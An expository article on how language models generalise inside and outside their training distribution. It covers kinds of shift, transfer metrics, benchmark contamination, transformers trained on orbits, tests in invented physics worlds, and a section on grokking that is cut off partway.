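# In-distribution and out-of-distribution reasoning in language models

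## What counts as inside and outside a model's training distribution

Whether a language model solves a reasoning problem, meaning one that takes several steps, depends a good deal on how closely the problem resembles the model's training data. Researchers therefore call a problem in-distribution if it comes from the same range of examples as the training data, and out-of-distribution if it differs from that data in some respect.

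*OMEGA* (Sun, Hu et al., 2025), a set of mathematics problems built to test this difference, gives a typical pair of problems. In training, a model counts the rectangles that fit inside a regular octagon, with every side of a rectangle lying along a side or a diagonal of the octagon. In the test, it does the same for a dodecagon, which has twelve sides. The two questions are worded almost identically, and the same method solves both, though the dodecagon takes more counting. A person who understood the octagon problem would expect to solve the dodecagon one given time, but a model trained only on smaller polygons may fail, however well it does on new problems about small polygons.

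### Training and test distributions

Formally, training examples are drawn from a probability distribution P_train and test examples from a distribution P_test. A test is in-distribution if the two are equal and out-of-distribution if they differ. They can differ in how often each kind of example appears, even when both include the same kinds. For example, if a model is trained on 99 additions for every subtraction and then tested on an even mixture, the test is out-of-distribution even though the training data included both operations.

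A problem can be new to a model and still be in-distribution. Song, Xu and Zhong (2024) show this with a copying task in *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*. They trained very small transformers (the type of network behind most current language models) on sequences of 64 tokens. In each sequence, a segment of 10 to 19 tokens appeared twice among random filler, and the model had to predict the second appearance from the first. Every training step used freshly generated sequences, so sequences almost never repeated. New sequences generated the same way were therefore unseen but in-distribution. For the out-of-distribution test, they lengthened the repeated segment to 25 tokens and made all tokens equally common, whereas in training some had been far more common than others.

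Early in training, a two-layer model learned which tokens were common and predicted those regardless of the sequence. Its error fell on the in-distribution test but not on the out-of-distribution test. Later it abruptly learned to copy, and its error dropped on both tests. A one-layer model only learned to predict common tokens.

Predicting common tokens is a shortcut, a rule that gives right answers on the training distribution but is not the rule that generated them. The copying shortcut was weak, but others fit the training distribution so well that they cannot be detected from in-distribution scores. For example, a model might accurately forecast a planet's next position without having learned the law of gravity. When several rules fit the same data, which one a learner adopts depends on its inductive bias, its tendency to prefer some rules over others.

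### Five kinds of shift

"Out-of-distribution" says only that something has changed. For reasoning problems, most of the changes that researchers study fall under five headings.

| What is new | Training example | Test example |
|---|---|---|
| Values | Compare the ages of people between 20 and 60 | Compare the ages of people between 80 and 100 |
| Number of steps | Word problems with 2 to 10 arithmetic operations | Word problems with 15 to 20 |
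| Wording or format | A sentence about an argument between Henry and Blake | The same sentence with strings of symbols for the names |
| Combination of known steps | Common factors of integers; roots of polynomials | The greatest common divisor of two polynomials |
| Rule | Sums in which "+" means add | Sums in which "+" means multiply |

The polynomial example comes from Sun and colleagues, and the Henry and Blake example from a blog post by Zhong about the copying research. The operation counts come from *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025). Success on problems that need more steps than any in training is called length generalisation.

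Of the five kinds of change, only a new rule changes the correct answer to a given question. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, a review of more than 400 papers, write the distribution of examples as p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x), where x is the input and y the correct output. New values, extra steps, new wording and new combinations change p(x), the mix of questions, but not p(y|x). Statisticians call this covariate shift. A new rule changes p(y|x). Hupkes and colleagues illustrate this with the phrase "it doesn't run", which is a complaint in a software review and praise in a mascara review. They also point out that nobody can say what good generalisation would be if training and test data simply contradict each other. A fair test of a new rule therefore states the rule in the prompt, which changes the input too.

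Actual tests often mix these kinds of shift. The copying test changed both length and token frequency, and a dodecagon combines a new value with more work. Some shifts don't fit the table well, such as Sun and colleagues' problems that need a new strategy. The training versions are small enough to solve by listing cases, while the test versions call for counting everything and subtracting what does not belong. When the researchers fine-tuned Qwen models on such pairs, they saw notable gains on more complex versions of a known problem, limited gains on combinations, and little or no gain where the strategy had to change. A claim that a model does or does not generalise therefore means little unless it specifies the kind of shift.

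### Training stages, chain of thought and pass@k

The phrase "training distribution" is ambiguous because developers train a model in stages, each with its own data. In pre-training, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict the next token on a broad corpus. Some developers add mid-training, which usually keeps the same objective but narrows the data towards the tasks that matter later. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates given answers or worked solutions. In reinforcement learning, it makes its own attempts and receives a reward, usually when a program confirms that the final answer is correct.

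A test problem can be outside the data used in one training stage but inside the data used in another. Sun and colleagues controlled what their fine-tuning set contained, but the pre-training corpus of the Qwen models is not public, so problems outside the fine-tuning distribution may still be within the pre-training distribution.

A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem in 2% of independent attempts, its chance of at least one success in 128 attempts is about 92%, so a large k reveals abilities that a single attempt usually misses, but it can also count lucky guesses as successes. Zhang and colleagues guard against this by counting an attempt as correct only if both its steps and its answer match the true solution.

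### Measuring transfer

Transfer is a change in performance on one task caused by training on another. The tasks may belong to different reasoning types, meaning families of problems solved by the same kind of steps, such as comparing values or planning routes. Suppose a model solves 40% of type A problems and 30% of type B problems, and after training on A alone it solves 80% of A and 40% of B. Its score rose by 40 percentage points on A and by 10 on B, a quarter as much. Transfer can be negative if training on A makes the model worse at B.

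*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares relative gains instead, and defines a Transferability Index for models trained on mathematics. The relative gain on each benchmark (a standard set of test problems) is (new score − old score) / old score. The index is the average relative gain on a group of non-mathematics benchmarks, divided by the average on the mathematics benchmarks and multiplied by 100. In the example above, A doubles and B rises by a third, so the index is 33, compared with 25 when using percentage points.

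Relative gains are unreliable when the starting score is low. One of the models in the study by Huan and colleagues has an index of +741.5 on non-mathematical reasoning, but nearly all of it comes from a single planning benchmark, where the score rose from 10.7 to 69.3. The model improved on one of the other three benchmarks and declined on two, and without the planning benchmark the same formula gives about −25. The starting score of 10.7 may also partly reflect answers in the wrong format, in which case much of the gain would come from learning the format rather than learning to plan. The scores before and after training on each benchmark are safer evidence of transfer than the ratio.

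An experiment on transfer also needs controls, because other things can raise the score on B, including further training itself. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, fine-tuned a Qwen3 model on general data mixed with reworded problems from MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning about short stories. On MuSR problems whose reworded versions they had left out, this model scored 9.9 points higher than an otherwise similar model trained without any reworded problems. But the second model had also gained 7.8 points during training. If we had only compared the first model's scores before and after training, we would have attributed almost 18 points to the reworded problems.

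Another possibility is that the training data for A included problems from B or close variants of them. Spiesberger and colleagues distinguish several levels of overlap. They split the MuSR benchmark in half, trained Olmo 3, a model with a public training corpus, on versions of one half, and tested it on both halves. Accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88% on each half. Training on texts that merely resembled MuSR problems made almost no difference, so familiarity with the topic does not explain the gain. The score on TrueDetective, a related benchmark, stayed close to 28%. They call this shallow generalisation, meaning that the model improves on unseen problems from the same benchmark but not on a related benchmark.

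The last step of that argument is weak, as they acknowledge. Random guessing on TrueDetective scores about 24%, and a test that is far too hard for a model may not show a real improvement, so a control benchmark needs a starting score well above chance. The pattern also doesn't always hold. When they trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of MBPP, a set of Python exercises, its score on the related benchmark HumanEval rose from 55.3% to 67.0%.

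### Why the boundary is hard to draw for large models

All of this assumes that someone knows P_train, but outsiders generally do not know it for a model trained on much of the web. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 AI companies on what they disclose and found that training data was among the most opaque subjects. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported results on. The average overall score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. New indicators and a different set of companies may explain part of the drop, but most companies scored in both years also declined.

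New disclosure laws may help a little. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, but Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz found in March 2026 that OpenAI, Google and xAI had not done so (*How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, 2026). California has required a "high-level summary" since January 2026 but does not define how much detail is enough, according to Mondaq's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect*. Even a thorough summary of sources would not show whether a corpus contains a particular puzzle. Many claims about out-of-distribution performance therefore rest on what Hupkes and colleagues call assumed shift, in which researchers assume, without checking, that the test differs from the training data.

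Even when a model's training corpus is open, there is no agreed way to measure how similar a test problem is to the training data. Spiesberger and colleagues searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a 1% sample of its pre-training data. They converted each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and looked for texts whose embeddings were close to those of test problems. Even among pairs with a similarity above 0.8, where the maximum is 1, only 60% to 85% were duplicates, meaning that learning to solve the training problem would be enough to solve the test problem. Using a language model to judge the candidates, they found at least one duplicate for every MBPP problem and for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a collection of programming-contest tasks. No standard filter they tried removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates. A different definition of a duplicate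 would change these figures and which test problems count as seen in training.

Interpolation and extrapolation can be defined geometrically by treating each example as a point in space. Interpolation is then predicting at points inside the convex hull of the training data (the smallest convex shape that contains all of it), and extrapolation is predicting at points outside it. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) shows that this definition stops working as the number of dimensions d grows. For points spread evenly through a ball, a new point is likely to fall inside the hull only if the training set has more than roughly 2^(d/2)/d examples, which is about 11 trillion at 100 dimensions. The paper reports the same problem with real images. Using 10 dimensions of a trained network's embedding, at least 90% of test images fell inside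 the hull of the training images. Using 30 dimensions, 14% did on the simplest dataset and 1% or fewer on the other two.

Those test images came from the same collections as the training images, and image classifiers handle such images well. Almost everything is therefore extrapolation in this geometric sense, including the in-distribution cases that models get right, so calling a case extrapolation does not predict failure. The experiments used images, but the geometry applies to text embeddings too. The definition by P_train and P_test still holds, since two distributions can be equal even when every new sample falls outside the hull. However, the location of a single problem does not show whether it is inside or outside the training distribution. Song and colleagues likewise write that a mathematical characterisation of out-of-distribution data "remains elusive" for natural language.

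### Distance as a matter of degree

A more workable view is that problems lie nearer to or further from the training data, and that any real task is familiar in some ways and new in others. Zhang and colleagues grade their problems this way, by number of operations. Problems with 2 to 10 operations match the pre-training range. Those with 11 to 14 lie just beyond it, where the pre-trained model still succeeds in some of 128 attempts, and those with 15 to 20 lie further out, where it almost never succeeds. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) controls the size of the shift more finely, by putting a single typo into each of a chosen percentage of the words in a set of simple stories.

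The distance between a task and the training distribution also shrinks as developers add data. Spiesberger and colleagues consider the objection that developers may not need out-of-distribution generalisation if they can bring every common task into the training distribution. They agree that such a model could be useful, but argue that its test scores should be reported with the caveat that they depend on this coverage. They add that even very good coverage may not be equivalent in practice to handling something new. The objection is strongest for routine work, where new problems resemble old ones, and weakest for research or rare emergencies.

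To tell which of these a model is doing, researchers need to control what it has seen, so many of the most informative experiments train models from scratch. The typo study uses stories written by GPT-4, which should contain no spelling mistakes, and a model that reads one character at a time, so a typo cannot also change how the text divides into tokens. Zhang and colleagues generate arithmetic problems from graphs of dependent quantities and keep separate sets for pre-training, mid-training and reinforcement learning, so they know exactly which numbers of operations and which story settings the model has seen at each stage. But their models have only 100 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), while the model that Huan and colleagues trained on mathematics has 14 billion. Researchers disagree about how much such small experiments prove about large models.

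## Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

Physics suits small experiments of this kind because researchers know the true rule exactly and can simulate as much data from it as they need. It also provides a simple analogy for out-of-distribution failure. A system may simulate physics well on one planet but badly on another because it has fitted data from the first without learning the law that covers both.

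### The same fall on Earth and on Mars

Without air resistance, an object that starts from rest falls d = ½gt² metres in t seconds, where g is the strength of gravity. Since g is 9.81 m/s² on Earth and 3.71 m/s² on Mars, an object falls 19.6 m in 2 seconds on Earth and 7.4 m on Mars. Suppose a model is trained only on falls on Earth and learns the rule d = 4.905t². The rule is exact for any fall on Earth, including durations that were not in the training data. For a 2-second fall on Mars, it still gives 19.6 m, which is 2.6 times the actual distance.

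More data from Earth would not expose the error. Half of 9.81 is 4.905, so the two rules give the same distance for every fall there. Other rules also give that distance, such as d = g²t²/19.62, which wrongly squares g.

| Rule | 2-second fall on Earth | 2-second fall on Mars |
|---|---|---|
| d = 4.905t² | 19.6 m | 19.6 m |
| d = ½gt² (correct) | 19.6 m | 7.4 m |
| d = g²t²/19.62 | 19.6 m | 2.8 m |

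To choose between these rules, a model needs either data on objects falling under at least one other value of g or an inductive bias that happens to favour the right rule.

The kind of shift depends on what the model receives as input. If it receives only t, the rule relating t to the answer is different on Mars, and no learner could get the answer right without more information. If the model also receives g, moving to Mars only changes the value of an input. But a model that has only received g = 9.81 has had no chance to learn how g affects the answer.

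### A transformer trained on orbits

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that predicts orbits also learns the law behind them. They compare the step from predicting orbits to learning that law with the step from Kepler to Newton. Kepler described orbits as ellipses and could predict where planets would be, but his ellipses did not help with tides or cannonballs. Newton's law of gravitation applies to orbits, tides and cannonballs. In MIT's article about the study, *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025), Vafa says, "What Newton offered was ideas that were able to generalize to new tasks."

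The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one star and between 1 and 10 planets. They varied the masses and the size and elongation of the orbits, and left out the planets' small pull on one another. Each system became a sequence of 1,000 observations of the bodies' x and y coordinates, taken either a week or six months apart. A special token at the start marked the interval. To turn positions into tokens, they divided each coordinate into about 7,000 bins.

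They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next token, as language models are pre-trained. It predicted orbits in new solar systems with an R² (the share of variation that the predictions account for) above 0.9999. Its mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller one step ahead, and about 1,000 times smaller 100 steps ahead, than that of a baseline that predicts each planet will stay where it was. But these results are in-distribution, so they do not show which rule the transformer uses.

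### The inductive bias probe

To find out, Vafa and colleagues examined how the transformer extrapolates when it learns a new task from very few examples. They call the procedure an inductive bias probe. It starts from a postulated state, meaning the information that determines what happens next according to some theory. For an orbit in Newtonian mechanics, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies. If the transformer represents orbits by this state, then two orbits in nearly the same state should get nearly the same answer on any new task that depends smoothly on the state. For orbits, the probe has five steps:

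1. Choose a random linear function of the state, and compute its value at one point in each of 100 orbit sequences. This gives a dataset of 100 examples.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the pre-trained transformer on that dataset.
3. Repeat with new functions until there are 100 fine-tuned copies.
4. Give every copy the same held-out orbits. For each pair of orbits, measure how far apart a copy's two predictions are, averaged over the copies.
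5. Do the same with an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state as its input, and compare the two sets of results.

If m_D is the copy fine-tuned on dataset D, the score for a pair of orbits x₁ and x₂ is −E_D[(m_D(x₁) − m_D(x₂))²]. The score is zero if each copy gives both orbits the same answer, and it becomes more negative as the answers differ more. The probe tests only whether the transformer and the oracle treat the same pairs of orbits as alike. It does not measure accuracy, because 100 examples are compatible with many functions of the state.

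It did not. The transformer made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in very similar states.

Vafa and colleagues also applied the probe to simpler worlds with discrete states. In one, an agent moves left or right along a row of positions. Models did well when the row had two or three positions, and worse as it grew to five. In another, they trained models on moves from the board game Othello, where different orders of moves can lead to the same board. The transformer's top prediction was a legal move 99.9% of the time. They then fine-tuned it on small datasets in which each board had a random label of 0 or 1. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, it scored 0.70 for giving the same board the same label and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. A transformer with no pre-training scored 0.71 and 0.84.

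The pre-trained transformer was more likely to give two different boards the same label if they allowed the same legal moves. Grouping boards this way works as a shortcut for the training task, because predicting a legal move depends only on which moves are legal.

Pre-training still helped a great deal on some new tasks. When the researchers fine-tuned the transformer to predict which colour had more tiles on the board, it was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% without pre-training. A model can therefore score poorly on the probe and still show substantial transfer, though the poor score does mean that its predictions are not organised around the board itself.

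### The laws of gravitation implied by its forces

Vafa and colleagues also tested whether the orbit transformer could predict force. Newton's law gives the force between two bodies as F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The researchers fine-tuned the transformer on our solar system, giving it the true force vector at 1% of the points, and had it predict the rest. It predicted them poorly, although an oracle that looked up the two most similar known states did well with the same amount of data.

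In a larger version, they fine-tuned the transformer to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 simulated systems. They then used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to relate the predicted forces to the true masses and distances. They ran the search on five random samples of the predictions and called each sample a galaxy.

| Sample | Force law that best fitted the transformer's predictions |
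|---|---|
| 1 | F ∝ (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| 3 | F ∝ cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | F ∝ cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of the five formulas leave out distance. The second and fifth can only vary between 0.54 and 1 times a constant, whatever the masses. The same search recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions in all five samples, so it can find the law when the predictions follow it.

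All five samples came from the predictions of one fine-tuned model on one test set, so the formulas should not be read as five laws stored inside the network. The formula changed from sample to sample, probably because no short formula fitted the predictions well. This is still evidence that the transformer had not learned Newton's law, but it is weak evidence of what the transformer had learned instead.

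There is also a physical objection to the test. The force on a planet depends on the planet's mass, but its path around a much heavier star hardly does, so a model cannot infer that mass from the orbit data, even though it appears in Newton's formula. Vafa and colleagues ran two checks. They included the true force at two points of every test orbit in the fine-tuning data, so that the masses were in effect known and only the distance changed. They also trained a new transformer on pairs of bodies of more similar mass, whose motion does depend on both masses. The probe results were still poor, and the implied law was F ∝ m₁/e^r. The checks answer much of the objection, although predicting positions did not require the model to output a force in either case.

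Finally, they ran a small test on three language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received a planet's position at 450 times and the strength of the force at 10 of them, and had to predict the remaining values. The prompt described a planet orbiting a sun but did not identify the values as forces. A solver who recognised them as forces could in principle have calculated the rest from one known value, since the force falls with the square of the distance. Most of the predictions were poor. But the test covered only five solar systems and did not include the full probe, which would have required fine-tuning proprietary models. It may also have tested the models' ability to guess what unlabelled numbers stand for more than their ability to use the law of gravitation.

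### What an orbit-only model can show about language models

The orbit experiment shows that a model can predict a sequence almost perfectly without having learned the law that generated it. Language models also learn by predicting the next token, so their accuracy on familiar problems cannot prove that they have learned the general rule.

This result does not show that language models fail in the same way. The orbit transformer was trained only on coordinates, without text or equations. Its only examples of gravity were planets in orbit, and an ellipse is enough to predict those. A language model's training data mixes many tasks, and one rule that serves all of them may be easier to learn than a separate shortcut for each. Vafa limits the claim to what models have done so far, and told MIT that the team was not asking whether they are capable of more.

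### Varying gravity and building in structure

The obvious remedy for a model that fails on Mars because its training data had only one value of g is to vary g and tell the model its value. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) did this in *Semigroup-JEPA* with a world model, a network that predicts how a scene will develop. The paper gives the example of a model trained on Earth's dynamics that generalises to those of Mars. The network compresses each video frame into a list of numbers, receives g as an extra input, and predicts the numbers for later frames. It was trained to predict several steps in a row from its own earlier predictions, so that it would learn to stop small errors from building up.

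In the training videos of flat shapes falling and colliding in a box, most values of g were between 3 and 5. The test used 25 values from −2 to 10, where a negative value means objects fall upwards. After 44 predicted frames, the network's errors for a falling square were 31% to 48% lower than those of DINO-WM, an existing world model. DINO-WM was slightly better at predicting the rotation of triangles, where small errors grow after a collision. In a separate test with a ball flying through the air, the network had the lowest position error at 22 of 25 values of g.

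These are improvements over other models, but a model can have a lower error and still get the physics wrong. The main comparisons also changed several things at once, including the training over several steps, so they do not show how much of the gain came from supplying g. In their abstract, Liu and colleagues credit most of the gain to the part of the network that compresses frames, but in their introduction they credit the part that predicts the next frames.

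Training on a range of values of g does not guarantee success outside that range. Wang, Priye and colleagues (2026) explain in *Stable and Counterfactually Robust Physical World Models* that two functions can agree everywhere in the training range and differ beyond it, so no amount of data from inside the range can decide between them. Restricting how the parameter enters the equations can. In their models, the rule for how a system changes must have the form θ·g(z) + h(z), where θ is the parameter, z is the state of the system, and g and h are learned functions (g is not gravity here).

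The falling object shows why this helps. Suppose we know only that the distance has the form d = g·A(t) + B(t), where g is again gravity and A and B are unknown. A 2-second fall covers 19.62 m on Earth and 3.24 m on the Moon, where gravity is 1.62 m/s². Dividing the difference in distance, 16.38 m, by the difference in gravity, 8.19 m/s², gives A = 2 at 2 seconds, and so B = 0. For Mars, the formula then correctly gives 3.71 × 2 = 7.42 m. Two values of g are enough because the assumed form rules out alternatives such as g².

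Wang and colleagues tested small networks, with roughly 9,000 parameters, on two simulated electromagnetic systems and a shallow layer of water. They changed the systems' parameters to values absent from training, sometimes reversing their sign. Reversing the sign of a charge is a severe test because it turns attraction into repulsion, so a model that has only fitted the original motion will predict forces in the wrong direction. The structured models transferred to the new values, while networks of equal size without the structure performed at chance or worse. The structure helped only with the parameters it covered, and when the researchers supplied no rule for how a parameter affects the system, errors were at least seven times larger than in-distribution errors.

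Neither system is a language model. One learns from video frames and the other from simulated physical states, and in both cases people decided in advance which quantity mattered. In the water experiment, Wang and colleagues supplied gravity rather than leaving the model to discover it. Still, these results show that the failure on another planet is not inevitable for neural networks, which can extrapolate some way beyond their training range when given varied data or suitable constraints.

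### Language models in invented physical worlds

Language models are difficult to test on ordinary physics because their training text contains so many physics problems and solutions. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, Zhang (2026) therefore tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on worlds with different physical laws, with five trials of each model in each world.

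Each trial had four stages, each in a separate session. The model first read 10 to 12 observations in everyday language and inferred a set of rules. It then restated the rules precisely, used them to make predictions about new situations, and reviewed its own work. Zhang banned terms such as "gravity" and "energy", depending on the world, so that the models would reason from the observations instead of repeating textbook physics. A trial passed only if the model succeeded at each of the first three stages and got every prediction right.

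In the first world, force is proportional to speed rather than acceleration (F = mv instead of F = ma). A steady push gives a steady speed at once, and an object stops as soon as the push ends. Six of 15 trials passed. Gemini failed four of its five trials because it went back to using F = ma. GPT-5.5 found the right rules and made the right predictions in all five of its trials, but failed three because its rules were repetitive or poorly organised. Without that extra requirement, nine of the 15 trials would have passed.

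The second world follows Aristotle's mechanics, in which heavier bodies fall faster and a vacuum is impossible. Again six of 15 trials passed, and many failures came from Newtonian ideas. For example, in one trial Claude predicted how a feather would fall in a vacuum instead of rejecting the premise.

No trial passed in the third, which Zhang calls Decay World. There, every directly measurable quantity in a closed system loses 1% of its value per second, so the swing of a spring shrinks from 10 cm to 3.7 cm in 100 seconds. Of 60 numerical predictions, 37 were right and 23 had the right direction but the wrong size. The most common error was assuming that energy was the quantity that decays. In ordinary physics, a spring's energy is proportional to the square of its swing, so if the energy fell by 1% per second, the swing would shrink by only about 0.5% per second and would still be about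 6 cm after 100 seconds.

This resembles the Earth-trained model on Mars, in that a familiar relation gives a wrong number in an unfamiliar world. Similar slips occur when researchers alter the rules of puzzles and arithmetic. But the evidence from this test is weak in several ways:

- **Sample size.** Even if the 15 trials in a world were independent, six passes would be compatible with a true pass rate anywhere from about 20% to 64%. Zhang presents the results as a description of these trials only.
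- **Strict scoring.** A single wrong prediction fails a trial, which is how a world with 62% correct numerical predictions ends up with no passes. Using a banned word also counts as a failure, even to deny that it applies.
- **Judging.** Claude and GPT models acted as judges, and a person settled the cases where they disagreed. In the first audited round for Aristotle's world, the person sided with the GPT judge in 14 of 17 disputes. In the F = mv world, the person sided with the Claude judge in 10 of 12. Nobody had to check the cases where both judges agreed, and both may have been wrong in some of them.
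- **No baseline.** All three worlds depart from modern physics. Without the same four-stage exercise in ordinary mechanics, we cannot tell how many failures come from the unfamiliar laws and how many from the demanding format.

The design of Decay World may also partly explain the results. If a circle's radius shrinks by 1% per second, its area shrinks by about 2%, so the rule cannot hold for every measurable quantity. A solver has to work out which quantities it covers.

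### Training on a physics simulator

Prabhudesai, Satpathy and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result in *Solving Physics Olympiad via Reinforcement Learning on Physics Simulators*. They used a physics simulator to build random scenes from parts such as blocks, pulleys and springs, and turned the recorded motion into questions, such as the speed of a block after 3 seconds. They then trained Qwen language models on these questions by reinforcement learning, rewarding final answers within 5% of the simulated value. Most of the models saw about 6,400 questions, none of which came from a real exam.

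All five models improved on a set of 77 mechanics problems from the International Physics Olympiad. The smallest, with 3 billion parameters, rose from 5.7% to 13.2%, and the strongest rose from 35.6% to 40.0%. The gains of 4.3 to 7.5 percentage points amount to only three to six more problems solved per model, but chance is a less likely explanation because all five models improved. On JEEBench, which draws on an Indian entrance exam, a 32-billion-parameter model rose from 34.4% to 52.3%. Many of its mechanics questions involve the same phenomena as the simulator.

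The details of the training data made a large difference, as the results for the 3-billion-parameter model show.

| Reinforcement learning data | Olympiad score |
|---|---|
| None | 5.7% |
| Simulator, find an unknown input such as a mass | 5.8% |
| Simulator, answer with a formula | 7.5% |
| Simulator, answer with a number, shortcuts left in | 7.1% |
| Simulator, answer with a number, shortcuts removed | 13.2% |
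| Real mathematics problems | 10.0% |

The shortcuts were questions that a model could answer correctly even if it oversimplified the scene. For example, a block may slide on a wedge that is free to move, and for some questions treating the two as one solid body gives the right number. Rewarding the final answer would then reinforce a wrong chain of thought. To find such questions, Prabhudesai and colleagues removed one part of the scene or glued two parts together, then ran the simulation again. If the answer stayed the same, they discarded the question. The filter removed only about 15% of the questions, but the gain on Olympiad problems was about five times larger with it than without it.

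Training on mathematics alone, shown in the last row of the table, produced more than half of the gain, so some of the improvement probably reflects better calculation or longer working rather than better physics. Training on the simulator scored 3.2 points higher than training on mathematics, a difference of between two and three problems. Simulator training also raised the larger model's score on a standard set of mathematics problems from 78.4% to 82.8%, which suggests that part of what it learned was general.

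The training method also mattered. Fine-tuning the 32-billion-parameter model on 200,000 solutions written by stronger models lowered its Olympiad score from 19.8% to 15.9%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 25.2%. The researchers suspect that imitating those solutions moved the model too far from its original state, so it lost some general skills.

These results are consistent with Zhang's. The simulator and the Olympiad obey the same laws and differ in wording and in how known steps combine, whereas Decay World changes the laws themselves. The results also fit with the orbit experiment, because the Qwen models had learned from a large body of text before the simulator training, and that training could improve their use of physics they had already met. In one exam problem, a rocket leaves a planet while a star also pulls on it, a scene that the simulator could not produce without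 new parts. The 32-billion-parameter model solved it in none of eight attempts before the training and in four of eight afterwards. This is a single, selected example of the kind of transfer that the orbit transformer did not show.

### Where the planet analogy fits language models

The analogy is limited because a language model's training data covers more than one planet. Textbooks and web pages give the general law, list the strength of gravity on many planets and work through problems that combine the two. Calculating a 2-second fall on Mars is therefore an ordinary exercise for a language model, closer to in-distribution than out-of-distribution. A language model can also use a value of g given in the prompt, whereas the rule d = 4.905t² fixes g at Earth's value.

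It fits better when a factor that matters never varied in the training data and no text explains its effect. For example, measurements from a single laboratory might all be taken at the same temperature, and a model trained on them could predict new readings well until the temperature changed. Testing the model on more readings from that laboratory at that temperature would not reveal the problem, just as measuring more falls on Earth would not distinguish between the rules in the first table.

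The Earth-trained model errs because it lacks the general law, whereas in invented worlds such as Decay World, the language models erred by applying a learned law where it does not hold. Data from more planets would correct the Earth-trained model's error, but more text about ordinary physics would not teach a language model when ordinary physics does not apply.

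## Composition and comparison in one small transformer

Two kinds of reasoning that look alike can generalise differently, even when the same network learns both from similar data. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) found the clearest case so far by training a small transformer on composition and comparison.

Composition chains two facts together. If Ana's spouse is Ben, and Ben was born in Lyon, then Ana's spouse was born in Lyon. Ben is the bridge entity, which connects the two facts but does not appear in the question "Where was Ana's spouse born?" Comparison determines how two values relate. If Ana is 34 and Carl is 51, Ana is younger.

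Both tasks require recalling two facts and combining them according to a rule. The transformer had to answer without a chain of thought, so it had to recall and combine the facts in a single pass through its layers. Researchers call this implicit or latent reasoning.

### Facts in combinations and facts alone

For composition, Wang and colleagues invented 2,000 entities and gave each 20 random relations to other entities, making 40,000 single facts. Because the facts were random, the network could only memorise them.

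The researchers set aside 5% of the facts, about 2,000, to appear in training only on their own. They combined the other 38,000 into two-step chains and, in the main experiment, trained on 273,600 of these chains, a little over a third of all the possible ones. The in-distribution test used the remaining chains. The out-of-distribution test used chains in which both facts came from the set that had only appeared alone. The network had therefore learned every individual fact used in either test, but it had never been trained on chains containing the facts in the out-of-distribution test.

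The comparison data followed the same plan. It covered 1,000 entities, each with 20 attributes such as age, and each attribute had one of 20 ranked values. In training, a tenth of these facts appeared only on their own, not in comparisons.

### Generalisation after very long training

On composition, the network fitted its training data to over 99% accuracy in about 14,000 steps. By then its accuracy on new in-distribution chains had not risen above 9.2%. Wang and colleagues continued training for about 50 times as long, and in-distribution accuracy rose until it was almost perfect. Generalisation that comes long after a network has fitted its training data is called grokking.

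| Test | Composition | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| New combinations of facts that also appeared in other combinations | Succeeds after very long training | Succeeds after very long training |
| Combinations of facts that appeared only alone | Fails, with accuracy at zero | Succeeds after very long training |

Out-of-distribution accuracy on composition was still zero after 2 million steps, or roughly 3,000 passes through the data. Larger networks learned in fewer steps but showed the same pattern.

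Wang and colleagues explain the delay by how much the network has to store. It can memorise every training example, which means storing 40,000 single facts and 273,600 two-step facts. Or it can store only the single facts, at most twice each, and chain them when needed, which takes no more than 80,000 stored facts. Memorising is quicker to learn, but training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which favours solutions that store less. Over a long time, this pushed the network towards chaining.

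Two results support this explanation. The network generalised earlier with stronger weight decay, and also with a higher ratio of two-step facts to single facts, which means that memorising requires storing more. At 18 two-step facts for each single fact, in-distribution accuracy reached 96.7% before the network had finished fitting the training data. Adding more entities at a fixed ratio made no such difference, so the ratio mattered more than the number of examples.

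### Where the network stores each fact

Comparison has only three possible answers (younger, older or the same), while composition has 2,000, and the datasets also differed in size. Either difference could have contributed to the gap between the two tasks, so Wang and colleagues looked inside the trained networks to find its cause.

A transformer processes its input in layers, each normally with its own weights. At every layer, the network holds a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token it has read. The researchers used a method called the logit lens to translate hidden states into the words they most resembled. They also replaced individual hidden states with ones from other questions to see whether the answer changed.

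For composition, the network reads three tokens, such as "Ana", "spouse" and "birthplace". After the long training, its eight layers divided the work as follows:

1. The first five layers look up Ana's spouse and hold the result, Ben, in the hidden state for "spouse". They carry "birthplace" forward for later use.
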